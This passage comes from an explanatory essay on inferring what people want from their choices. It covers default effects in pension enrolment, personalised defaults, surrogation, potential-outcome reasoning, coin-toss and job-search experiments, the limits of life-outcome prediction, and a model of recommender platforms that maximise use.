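One remedy is matching, which assumes that employees with the same income, age, sex and race have the same preferences on average, whether or not the default sways them. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of low-paid and high-paid staff. Among the low-paid, 30% enrol when they have to sign up and 80% when enrolment is automatic, so half are consistent choosers, and 60% of those prefer to enrol. Among the high-paid, the figures are 70% and 90%, so 80% are consistent choosers, and 87.5% of those prefer to enrol. Across the firm, about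 77% of consistent choosers prefer enrolment. Matching assigns each employee whom the default sways the average preference of consistent choosers in their pay group. Because most of the swayed employees are low-paid, the estimated share of them who prefer enrolment is lower, at about 68%.

Goldin and Reck did this with the real data and estimated that about 71% of the swayed employees preferred enrolment. The estimates depend heavily on what an analyst is willing to assume:

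| Assumptions | Swayed employees who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| First three only | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, and swayed employees are no keener on enrolment than the rest | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| All four, and swayed employees have the same preferences as the rest | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| All four, with matching | 70.9% | 75.0% |
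| All four, and people ignore the default only when enough is at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The ranges come from arithmetic. With all four assumptions, at least the 49.1% who signed up unprompted prefer enrolment, and at least the 14.1% who left do not. If contrarians are possible, all 14.1% who left could be contrarians. The 49.1% would then include an equal number of contrarians, leaving only 35.0% who certainly prefer to enrol.

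Matching works best if some people are more passive than others for reasons unrelated to the choice. But people may also follow a default because they don't much care which option they get, and the last row is based on that assumption. In that case, the employees swayed by the default are the ones who are nearly indifferent. They should be more evenly divided than people with strong views, so the estimate for them falls to 56%.

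We can't tell from payroll records which account is right. *Saving for retirement* (Clement 2020), a Minneapolis Fed article covering research, gives some reason to doubt that matching on income and age is enough. It reports that the best predictor of who accepts the default under automatic enrolment is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. When employees have to sign up, financial literacy matters most. Employers rarely have a record of either trait.

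Goldin and Reck suggest an experiment in which a firm makes the decision easier for a random group, through simpler forms or financial counselling, and compares the newly consistent choosers with those who were already consistent. In their privacy example, suppose clearer controls change the share giving permission to 45% when customers must opt in and 50% when they must opt out. Consistent choosers rise from 75% of customers to 95%. Newcomers who prefer to give permission make up 5% of all customers, and newcomers who prefer privacy make up 15%. So three quarters of the newcomers want privacy, and the majority among consistent choosers switches from permission (53%) to privacy (53%). The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how wrong an analyst could be to assume that people who follow the default want what everyone else wants.

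### Whom the default affects

This gap is serious because the people the default affects are the ones whose preferences are hardest to discover. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, illustrates this with a sandwich shop that gives each customer a free apple or orange. The shop has room for only one of the two baskets next to the till. The share of customers who take an apple is 80% when the apples are there and 40% when the oranges are.

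Sunstein and Thaler had proposed choosing the default that the fewest people reject. 20% of customers pass over apples placed by the till and 40% pass over oranges placed there, so this rule favours apples. But everyone who passes over the nearer fruit is a consistent chooser (leaving contrarians aside) and will get the fruit she prefers wherever the baskets stand. The rule compares the 40% who always take apples with the 20% who always take oranges, and leaves out the other 40%, who are the only customers affected by the owner's decision. Their other suggestion, to follow the majority when most people choose the same option under both defaults, has the same fault.

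If the owner could find out what all his customers prefer, he could work out by subtraction what those who follow the display prefer. Suppose he hides both baskets for a week and asks people which fruit they would like, and 55% say apples. Consistent choosers account for 40 of those 55 points, so 15% of all customers follow the display and prefer apples, while the other 25% who follow it prefer oranges. He should put the oranges by the till, because 85% of customers would then get the fruit they prefer, against 75% with the apples there, even though most customers prefer apples.

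Goldin adds two qualifications. First, if rejecting a default takes real effort, consistent choosers also gain from a default that suits them, so their preferences should get some weight. Second, asking people to choose without a default may not remove every bias. For example, a new employee who had a pension in her last job may see enrolling as a continuation, while one who had none may see it as a change.

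By Goldin's standard, the case for automatic enrolment at the insurance firm depends on what the swayed employees prefer. Both point estimates that allow for selection, 71% and 56%, suggest that most of them favour enrolment. But without further assumptions, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

When a default is set high, the people who stay in it can be people it does not suit. PLANSPONSOR's *What Happens When Default Rates Are High?* describes a firm that set its default contribution at 12% of salary. Three quarters of employees opted out, and the quarter who stayed included many on lower incomes. The economist David Laibson comments that such households do not need to save 12%, because the state pension already replaces much of their income. He suggests tailoring defaults more to the individual.

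Similarly, Goldin and Reck estimate that most employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. The career newcomer is 24. If she took a low-paid first job at such a firm and expected to leave within two years, a default that suited most of her colleagues might not suit her.

### A million guinea pigs

In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), law professors Porat and Strahilevitz propose tailoring defaults to individuals. They begin with people who die without a will, whose property the law divides by the same default rule for men and women. Yet studies of wills found that 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouses, compared with 34% of married mothers. One explanation is that widowers remarry more often, and mothers worry that the money will go to a second family. Porat and Strahilevitz argue that separate defaults for men and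 women would come closer to what people wanted.

They call a default based on one such characteristic "crude" and would prefer "granular" defaults that combine many. To create these, they propose that the American government recruit a million residents as "guinea pigs", pay them, explain the options thoroughly and give them plenty of time to decide. Their choices would then become the defaults for those of the other 314 million residents who most resembled them in personality, demographics and behaviour. Anyone could view and correct her own profile, or reject the default.

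Porat and Strahilevitz compare this to Netflix's old system for matching users by their film ratings. It is collaborative filtering with better-informed neighbours. It has an advantage over Goldin and Reck's method because a random sample of residents would include people who normally follow defaults, so their considered preferences would count too. The selection problem would return if only volunteers took part. Porat and Strahilevitz acknowledge that this problem also affects the example of wills, because people who die without one tend to be younger and poorer than people who made one.

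Porat and Strahilevitz reply to a long list of objections, some more convincingly than others. The easiest to answer may be that people will change their behaviour to get better terms. A Canadian credit-card company found that customers who bought felt pads for their furniture were unusually reliable borrowers. Once people know this, anyone can buy felt pads before applying for a loan. Porat and Strahilevitz reply that companies keep most such correlations secret, that pretending to be someone else is tiresome, and that a profile that helps in one setting may hurt in another. A person who dislikes a default can also usually ask for a different term. They concede that the problem would be much worse if sellers refused to negotiate.

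Cross-subsidy is a harder problem. Dana researches everything she buys and almost never returns it, while Jim buys on impulse and often returns things. If both pay the same price and only Jim gets a right to return goods, Dana subsidizes his returns. Porat and Strahilevitz point out that a uniform right of return already has this effect. They would either charge each customer for the expected cost of the right or, if the price must be the same, give the right to Dana and withhold it from Jim. The second solution gives up the original aim, because Jim's guinea pigs would surely choose a free right of return. A default without one reflects what he costs the shop, not what he wants. The guinea pigs' choices are a good guide only if the guinea pigs face the prices that people like them would pay.

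One objection is privacy, because matching people to guinea pigs requires collecting a great deal of information about them. Porat and Strahilevitz accept this trade-off and expect many people to share more once they see the benefit. They also suggest using profiles to protect privacy, by switching off online tracking for anyone who resembles the guinea pigs who refused it. This would help people who never change their settings, but a company would have to track them before it could predict that they would refuse tracking.

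Porat and Strahilevitz answer the charge of stereotyping by arguing that every default relies on statistics about a group. A uniform default treats each person as an average member of the whole population, while a personal one uses a group more like that person. This is a fair reply to a complaint about accuracy, but they recognise that an accurate default can still do harm. Their example is surnames after marriage. Around nine in ten American wives take their husband's name, so a default that changed the names of brides but not grooms would match most couples' choices. They reject it because it would reinforce an unequal custom, which may itself have shaped what women want. They are more open to a default that combines many characteristics, since it would leave some women's names alone and might change some men's.

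Adding variables probably does not remove the problem. If the custom shaped the guinea pigs' preferences, a finer default passes on that influence more precisely. Porat and Strahilevitz would consider keeping one default for everybody on matters that society regards as fundamental, such as a tenant's right to a habitable home, and letting people give it up only by an explicit choice. A separate question is whether a service may set a personal default without asking.

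They worry less about people changing. In one study, personality scores at ages 33 and 42 had an average correlation of 0.85 for men and 0.78 for women. But they note that personality is far less stable between early and late adulthood, so a profile of someone aged 24 may go out of date sooner.

### Evidence from defaults that differ

Some employers already use crude personal defaults. In *Incorporating Employee Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*, Goda and Manchester (2010) studied a large employer that let its staff choose between an old pension plan, which promised a set income, and a new one, whose payout depended on contributions and investment returns. Employees who made no choice moved to the new plan if they were under 45 and otherwise stayed in the old one. By comparing people on either side of the cut-off, they estimated that the default changed the chance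 of being in a given plan by 60 percentage points.

People aged 44 and 46 presumably want much the same from a pension, so by Goldin and Reck's reasoning only about 40% of employees near the cut-off were consistent choosers. The employer could not have learned from the final enrolment figures whether 45 was the right cut-off, because the default had largely produced them.

A Dutch experiment shows that different defaults may sway different people. In *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025), de Bresser and Knoef asked survey respondents whether they would keep their pension contributions as they were, suspend them or double them, for one, three or five years. Some respondents saw a three-year suspension as the default and others a three-year doubling. Each default raised the share of respondents choosing it by 22 percentage points. According to an earlier version, *Heterogeneous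 Default Effects on Retirement Saving* (2019), fewer than 10% chose either option without such a default.

Although the totals were equal, the two defaults affected different groups. The suspension default had most effect on people with low incomes and large pension entitlements. The doubling default had most effect on people who were patient, did not procrastinate and, above all, were impulsive. So how easily someone is swayed depends on the default, and a service could not measure it once and use the result everywhere. An employer who had worked out what the followers of one default wanted would have to do so again for a different default.

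The effect on savings also depended on what each person would otherwise have done. A default that doubles contributions for a year changes little for someone who would have doubled them anyway, but a lot for someone who would have suspended them. So two groups could follow a default equally often and see very different changes in their pensions.

A related experiment gives less support for copying other people's choices. In *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions*, Zijlstra, de Bresser and Knoef (2020) found that people with small pensions chose to suspend contributions just as often as people with large ones. Savings and home equity made no difference either. People for whom a default might be unsuitable accepted it as often as others did, although changing it took only a few clicks. If people's choices are so weakly related to their circumstances, even a consistent choice may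 be weak evidence of what is good for the chooser. The turnover data from the American firm were more encouraging, but those employees were deciding about their own pay, while the Dutch respondents were answering a survey.

### Experts as the reference group

Another way to find careful choosers is to pick people who know the subject. Economists identify these experts by occupation, experience or knowledge and use their choices as a guide for everyone else. Goldin and Reck see their method as an extension of this research. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), a well-known example by Bart Bronnenberg and three co-authors, found that American pharmacists bought a national brand of headache remedy instead of the shop's own version only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer.

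Headache pills suit the method well. The shop's own brand and the name brand contain the same active ingredient, and pharmacists, like their customers, presumably want to get rid of a headache without overpaying. The two groups differ mainly in what they know, so a shop would probably help its customers by putting its own brand at the front of the shelf.

The inference is weaker when experts may also want different things. Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found that doctors giving birth were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers. Better information could explain this, but so could a different attitude to surgery. Extending experts' choices to other people requires assuming, as matching does, that people who look alike in the data have the same preferences on average. Goldin and Reck's method at least doesn't require deciding in advance who the experts are.

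Critics would be a doubtful reference group for the film newcomer, since someone who has seen five thousand films may be tired of plots that a casual viewer enjoys. The career newcomer has a bigger problem, because the people who know laboratory work best have done it for years, but they chose it, and most people who disliked it have left. A careers service could instead recruit biology graduates of her age and give them a month to study the options. They would choose more carefully than she can in an afternoon, but they would still be choosing between jobs they had never done.

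## How life turned out for people who took each path

A biology graduate could study teaching and laboratory work for a month and still not know what ten years of either is like. One old view gives the experience of people who have done the work more weight than anyone's choice beforehand. Its best-known statement is in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all people who know both clearly prefer it, and not out of a sense of duty.

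Mill was ranking kinds of pleasure, such as intellectual and bodily pleasures, and most adults have some experience of each. His test works less well for occupations. Few people have spent ten years teaching and ten years in a laboratory, and most who have done both gave up one for the other. Someone who left teaching for research is a competent judge in Mill's sense, but she had a reason to leave, and a panel of people like her would make teaching look worse than it is for those who stay. The work may also have changed what she values.

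Mill noticed that some people who know the higher pleasures abandon them for lower ones, which seems to count against his ranking. He replied that these people have lost their capacity for the higher pleasures and so no longer qualify as judges. A careers service should be wary of this reasoning, because the service could use it to dismiss anyone who disagreed with its advice.

### Asking someone who has been there

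Surrogation means predicting one's own reaction to an experience from the report of someone who has had it. That person needs to have tried only the option in question.

Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, compared two ways for undergraduate women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some women saw the man's profile and photograph before predicting. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. After predicting, each woman received the information she had lacked, so they all went into the date knowing the same things. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, using the other woman's report instead of the profile and photograph halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment. The sample is 25 women in the abstract and 33 in the magazine, possibly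 because the magazine included the women who were first to meet each of the eight men and so had no report to read.

The second experiment used a less pleasant event. Eighty-eight students each wrote a story, believing that someone would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. Half of them read full descriptions of the types. The other half learned only how one earlier student had felt when told they were the least flattering type. The researchers then told everyone they were that type. Students who had relied on the earlier student's reaction made 63% smaller errors in predicting their own feelings than those who had read the descriptions.

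Few participants believed this worked. Three quarters of the women thought the profile would have given them the better prediction of their date, and 84% would prefer a profile for a future date. A separate group of 63 students, who only heard about the personality experiment, also expected the descriptions to be more useful.

An earlier experiment suggests why another person's report can predict feelings better than a description can. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes a study in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, arguably because they imagined the prize and forgot about the tedium. Those who had only another person's rating predicted well, because the rating already reflected the task. Job descriptions also make it easy to overlook the tedious parts. The career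 newcomer can read about a teacher's duties and salary, but a teacher's rating of her own week also reflects the marking and the commute.

Still, a study of 25 women on five-minute dates is weak evidence for a method of choosing a career, and effects found in small psychology experiments often shrink when the experiments are repeated. Some of the same researchers later made more modest claims. In *Predicting what we will like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) report that a stranger's reaction sometimes leads to better predictions than a description does, and is sometimes as useful as a friend's.

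How well surrogation works depends on how much people differ, and Gilbert thinks they differ little. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he predicts that two randomly chosen people who ranked all human experiences from best to worst would agree almost completely. He accepts that surrogation does poorly where reactions vary widely, but considers such cases rare. The joke ratings that Analytis and colleagues used seem to be such a case, since copying a random person worked less well than going by the length of the joke. Gilbert could still be right about overall agreement, because nearly everyone prefers a good meal to a broken leg. But recommenders mostly have to choose between much closer options, where personal differences matter more.

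A little arithmetic shows what more witnesses can add. Suppose each person's reaction to an experience is *m* + *e*, where *m* is the average reaction and *e* is a personal deviation with variance σ². If the newcomer copies one stranger, her expected squared error is 2σ², because the stranger's deviation adds to her own. If she copies the average of *n* strangers, it is

σ²(1 + 1/n)

With ten strangers the error is 1.1σ², and even a million can't bring it below σ². After the first few reports, a service gains more from finding people who resemble her than from adding more strangers. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* gives a fuller model, in which the benefit of consulting a crowd depends on how similar its preferences are to your own, how diverse its members are, and how sharply people discriminate between the options.

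People also tend to discount reports they find surprising. Walsh and Ayton asked 639 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine a diagnosis and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Some learned only that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, and some received both. Predictions were lowest with the description alone, higher with both, and highest with the patients' rating alone, but even that group expected to be less happy than the patients were. Four further studies found the same discounting, and a larger sample of patients did not remove it.

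Walsh and Ayton could not give anyone kidney disease, so they treat 6.5 as the best estimate of how the respondents would really feel if they had it. But part of the discount may be reasonable, because patients who had died or were too ill to answer could not be among the ten. The rating therefore describes those for whom things had gone fairly well. A service that collects reports only from working teachers has the same problem.

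### The life nobody observes

A teacher's report describes how teaching went for her, but it can't show how her life would have gone if she had worked in a laboratory. The choice between the two careers depends on comparing those outcomes.

Statisticians express the comparison with potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced and Donald Rubin later revived. Y(A) is how a person would fare on path A, and Y(B) is how she would fare on path B. The effect on her of taking A instead of B is Y(A) − Y(B). Her counterfactual life course is how her life would have gone on the path she didn't take. Nobody can observe it, so nobody ever observes the effect on a single person.

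Comparing people who chose A with people who chose B does not fill the gap, because they may have differed from the start. A randomised trial makes the two groups alike on average and so reveals the average effect. It still says surprisingly little about individuals. Suppose a trial assigns people to two paths at random, and 60% are satisfied on A and 50% on B. Two very different populations could produce this result:

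| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied on either path | 50% | 10% |
| Satisfied only on A | 10% | 50% |
| Satisfied only on B | 0% | 40% |
| Satisfied on neither | 40% | 0% |

In the first population, A is at least as good as B for everyone. In the second, the choice of path decides whether 90% of people are satisfied, and sending everyone down A fails 40% of them. The trial can't distinguish the two, or any mixture in between. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the general limits. If P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the shares satisfied on each path, then

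max(0, P<sub>A</sub> − P<sub>B</sub>) ≤ share satisfied only on A ≤ min(P<sub>A</sub>, 1 − P<sub>B</sub>)

Here the share satisfied only on A lies between 10% and 50%. The average effect, ten points, is the difference between that share and the share satisfied only on B, so the share satisfied only on B lies between 0% and 40%.

A larger trial would not narrow these ranges, but Mueller and Pearl show that a survey of people who chose for themselves can. Researchers usually distrust such surveys because the people who choose one path differ from those who choose the other. Suppose half of people choose A and half choose B, and 80% are satisfied on each path. The trial showed that only 50% would be satisfied if everyone took B, and 60% if everyone took A. The 30 points between 50% and 80% can only come from people whom A satisfies and B would not. By the same reasoning, the 20 points between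 60% and 80% must come from people whom only B satisfies. So at least 30% are satisfied only on A and at least 20% only on B, even though the survey alone suggests that the choice makes no difference. These minimums rule out the first population.

### Whether a recommendation needs the missing life

Mueller and Pearl conclude that advice to an individual should be based on how a treatment would affect that person, even when researchers can only estimate limits on that effect. They imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. A policy-maker might not care which is true, but a patient considering the drug for mild pain relief would care a great deal.

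The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn consider this approach dangerous. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), they argue that a doctor needs to predict only how patients like this one fare with the treatment and how they fare without it. She should choose the option with the better prediction. If she does this for every patient, as many will recover as her information allows, and more will die under any rule that sometimes chooses differently.

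Dawid and Senn use one of Mueller and Pearl's own examples. In a trial, 49% of men survive with a drug and 21% without it. In a survey, 70% of men choose the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both among those who choose it and among those who don't. Together the two sources imply that the drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%. Dawid and Senn imagine a doctor who follows "first, do no harm" by treating only if the chance of benefit is at least three times the chance of harm. She would leave every man untreated, and 21% would survive instead of 49%.

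The disagreement depends on whether a harm should weigh more than an equal benefit. Suppose a careers service recommends A only if the people who gain from it outnumber those who lose, with each loser counted twice. In the first population in the table it should recommend A, because 10% gain and nobody loses. In the second it should recommend B, because 50% gain and 40% lose, and twice 40% is more than 50%. The service can't tell from the trial which population it faces, so it can't apply its rule. If gains and losses count equally, the unknown share cancels out and A is better in both. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that the unequal weighting treats one option as acting and the other as refraining. That may suit the choice of whether to take a drug, but teaching and laboratory work are both careers, so choosing either one is acting.

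Dawid also objects to the counterfactuals themselves. In his view, it makes sense to talk about what would have happened to a particular patient only if the present state of the world determines everything that follows. Whether the career newcomer would have been satisfied in a laboratory might depend on which supervisor she happened to get, and there may be no fact about which one she would have got.

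Dawid and Senn have the better argument about how to choose between A and B on given information. But Mueller and Pearl's ranges are useful for deciding whether to seek more information. If everyone could take the path that suited them, the share satisfied would be 60% in the first population and 100% in the second. Learning more about each person would therefore gain the service nothing in the first population, but could raise the share satisfied by up to 40 percentage points in the second.

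One of the most useful things to learn is which path the person would pick. Dawid and Senn show that a trial and a survey together reveal how people with each inclination would fare on either path. In the career example, people inclined towards B make up half the population, and 80% of them are satisfied on B. Only 50% of the whole population are satisfied there, so the figure for people inclined towards A must be 20%. The same step gives the remaining figure:

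| | Satisfied on A | Satisfied on B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would choose A | 80% | 20% |
| People who would choose B | 40% | 80% |
| Everyone | 60% | 50% |

Defaulting to A would satisfy 60% of people, and asking them which path they preferred would satisfy 80%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, use this kind of calculation to resolve much of the disagreement between the two camps. In the drug example, every man who would have avoided the drug dies if he takes it, and every man who would have chosen it dies without it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever Mueller and Pearl's method detects that a treatment harms some people, comparing averages within these two groups detects it too.

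People's inclinations are useful here only because the choosers in the invented survey did better than the trial groups. The calculation also requires the people in the trial and the survey to be alike, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible. They cite an arthritis trial in which patients taking the same drug fared differently in two branches, even though the protocols were nearly identical. They think it safer to assume that the same option will do better in another group than to assume that it will do better by the same amount.

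The career newcomer has no settled plans, so she may have no inclination she can report. The service could use another trait, such as how sociable she is, but it would have to ask her or observe something that bears on the answer. Dawid and Senn show that guessing without such information adds nothing, because the service would have to average over all the possibilities, which just returns the figure for everyone.

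### Deciding by coin toss

Nobody can randomly assign people to quit their jobs, but the economist Steven Levitt came close with a coin toss. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes a website where visitors chose a dilemma they were struggling with, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, and tossed a virtual coin. Depending on the result, the site advised them either to make the change or to leave things as they were for at least two months. It collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job. Levitt asked participants after two and six months how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10.

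The people who made an important change were about a point happier than those who did not. But they were also younger, poorer and less likely to be married, and may have differed in ways that Levitt could not measure. The coin gets around this problem, because people who got heads were on average the same beforehand as people who got tails. And many of them obeyed it. Two months later, people whom the coin had told to change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have done so. On important decisions the difference was about 12 points. Levitt could then estimate the effect of changing as

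(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The division is necessary because most people did what they would have done anyway, so the difference in happiness has to come from the few whose choice the coin changed. Across all decisions, making a change raised happiness by 0.476 points after six months. On important decisions the gain was about one standard deviation, with large effects for leaving a job and ending a relationship. After two months the effect on important decisions was not clearly different from zero, so a service that checked on its users only then would have missed the gain. In the later published version, Levitt (2021) adds that people assigned by the coin toss to make an important change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

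These estimates describe only the people whom the coin swayed, much as a default affects only the employees who follow it. Payroll records could not show what those employees wanted, but Levitt's method shows how the people swayed by the coin fared, which is an advantage of studying outcomes. The results apply only to people who are almost evenly torn. Levitt notes that forcing random couples to divorce would be uninformative even if it were possible, since most of them are happily married. His results support telling someone who has agonised over her job for months that people in her position tended to be happier after leaving, but they do not support nudging everyone to resign.

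Levitt recruited mostly from the audience of his books and podcast, and his participants were young, educated, mostly male and unusually willing to let a coin decide. Many did not reply to the follow-up surveys; he received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. Friends' reports showed that participants who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to answer (about 86%, compared with 80% of those who had not).

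A more serious worry is that the formula assumes the coin affects happiness only through the decision. For important decisions, the formula divides by about 0.12, which multiplies any other effect of the coin by about eight. If just being told to change raised people's reported happiness by 0.1 points, it would add about 0.8 points to the estimate. The lack of a clear effect at two months is somewhat reassuring, because such a lift should have been strongest early on.

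### Testing advice by its results

Services that recommend occupations can measure outcomes more directly by giving the advice to a random half of their users. Belot, Kircher and Muller did this in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), inviting about 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh to search for work in a computer room once a week for twelve weeks. After the first few weeks, half of them got a new search page that suggested more occupations, based partly on the jobs that others in the same line of work had moved to and partly on overlapping skills. These jobseekers searched more widely and got more interviews. The gains were largest for people who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for several months.

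The tool's suggestions came largely from what other people had done, and the trial then tested whether following those suggestions helped. A service can use choices in this way to generate ideas and outcomes to check them. An interview is an early outcome, though, and doesn't show whether anyone liked the job. In a later trial with long-term unemployed people in the UK, the same researchers looked at stable employment and earnings instead. The effects were positive, but statistically clear only among people who had used the site to search at least once.

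Job search advice can help each person less when many people receive it. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022), Altmann, Glenny and colleagues report a large Danish experiment that gave unemployed people information about vacancies and suggestions of occupations. The share of jobseekers who received this advice varied by region. In regions where fewer than half received it, recipients' earnings and working hours rose by about 9% over the following year. The benefit shrank where more people received it, because people with the same advice applied for the same jobs. Potential outcomes as set out above assume that how one person fares on a path does not depend on who else takes it. If a popular chatbot recommended laboratory work to every biology graduate, the records of past graduates would overstate what the career newcomer could expect.

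Refugee resettlement has this constraint because each town can take only a limited number of refugees. Bansak and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), used past records to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location from traits such as age, education and country of origin. Their algorithm then assigned people to locations to raise predicted employment as far as capacity allowed. The predicted employment rate rose from 34% to 48% for a group of refugees in the United States, and from 15% to 26% for asylum seekers in Switzerland.

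The records suit this purpose unusually well because officials, rather than the refugees, chose most of the locations, so people who did well in Zurich had generally not gone there because they expected to. The method also fits Dawid and Senn's approach, since it compares predicted outcomes in each place and requires no claim about what would actually have happened to any individual elsewhere. However, the gains are only predictions from the model, and a field trial would be needed to confirm them.

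Employment is also only part of what is good for a refugee, and the original algorithm did not account for where refugees wanted to live. Two of its designers later worked with Avidit Acharya on a procedure that assigns refugees by their own rankings of locations, as long as average predicted employment stays above a set minimum. Officials still have to decide how much employment to give up to meet refugees' preferences.

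### How predictable a single life is

Other people's lives don't allow precise predictions about one person's, which limits all these methods. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on about 4,200 American families, including thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and only about 5% in outcomes such as whether the family had been evicted. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

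A model that explains 20% of the variation in outcomes reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average for everyone, since √0.8 is about 0.89. Explaining 5% reduces it by less than 3%.

More data and newer methods have improved on this for some outcomes. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) describes life2vec, a Danish model that treats a person's jobs, income and diagnoses as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, scoring about 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko et al., 2025) describes a similar model, trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain to predict more than a thousand diseases. Given one person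 who later developed a disease and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the person who developed it about 76% of the time on average, and about 70% of the time when predicting ten years ahead.

Disease and death have biological causes that build up over years, and medical records capture many of them. Satisfaction with an occupation may depend more on events that have not yet happened, such as a change of manager. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed families from the Fragile Families study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and found that part of the prediction error came from events after the data ended and from things the surveys had never asked about. Better models can't remove the error caused by later events, but asking more questions might reduce the error caused by missing information.

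A recommendation also needs a harder prediction than any of these, because it has to compare how the same person's life would go on each path, and only one of those lives will ever appear in the data. A model could predict very accurately who will be satisfied and still be useless for advice, if the people it expects to be satisfied would be satisfied on any path.

A service could also be almost certain which path is the better default and still have very little idea how the career newcomer would fare on it. In the example where 60% of people are satisfied on path A and 50% on path B, a trial with 10,000 people on each path would measure the ten-point difference to within about 1.4 points, but the path someone took would explain only about 1% of the variation in satisfaction.

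## Working back from a person's behaviour to what they want

Other people's records leave most of the differences between people's lives unexplained, so a service also has reason to study what the newcomer herself does. But her behaviour can be hard to interpret. She may watch a third episode because she loves the series, because she wrongly believes it is the last one, or because it started automatically.

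Some computer scientists and economists treat behaviour as a noisy product of a person's wants, beliefs and lapses. To infer the wants, a system has to model the beliefs and lapses too. A recommendation service has little data on a new user, so it has to learn from other people what typical lapses look like. It also has to correct for those people's own lapses when it uses their records. If thousands of viewers stayed up later than they meant to watching a series, collaborative filtering that doesn't correct for this will recommend the series to a new user as something people like her enjoy.

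### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. The paper studies a platform in the host's position, run only to benefit its users but with data only on how much they consume. The problem would therefore arise even without advertising or greed.

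In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next with probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self until it loses interest, and nothing after that. It stays interested after each item with probability *q*. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

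On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. So the averages for a session are

Use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

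Suppose *W* is 1 and the service starts with content that nobody finds moreish. It then makes one of three changes:

| Version of the service | p | q | v | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Each change raises viewing from two items to five. One more than doubles the user's benefit and the other two reduce it, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. The padded version involves no lapse. It is like a repair tutorial cut into a long series, which people watch to the end because they still need to fix the tap. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises use is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or be padded,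 holding her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, the user's consumption rises to six items when *p* reaches 0.8, and her benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point she stops coming, so the platform's figures would improve steadily until it lost one of its heaviest users.

The model also makes some of the evidence from Netflix harder to interpret. Aridor and colleagues found that an improved recommender raised total viewing, most likely because people got films they liked more. But total viewing alone can't rule out that the new recommendations were just harder to stop watching.

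How much people use a platform can still indicate how much they benefit from it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising use comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Content can also be both moreish and valuable, as a gripping series may be both harder to stop and better to watch. But adding worthless items can raise the benefit while reducing use. Suppose reminders to take a break replace a fifth of the items in the moreish version. These reminders have no value, no moreishness and almost no chance of satisfying whatever the user came for. By the formulas above, the average session falls from five items to four, counting the reminders, and the benefit rises from 1 to 2.

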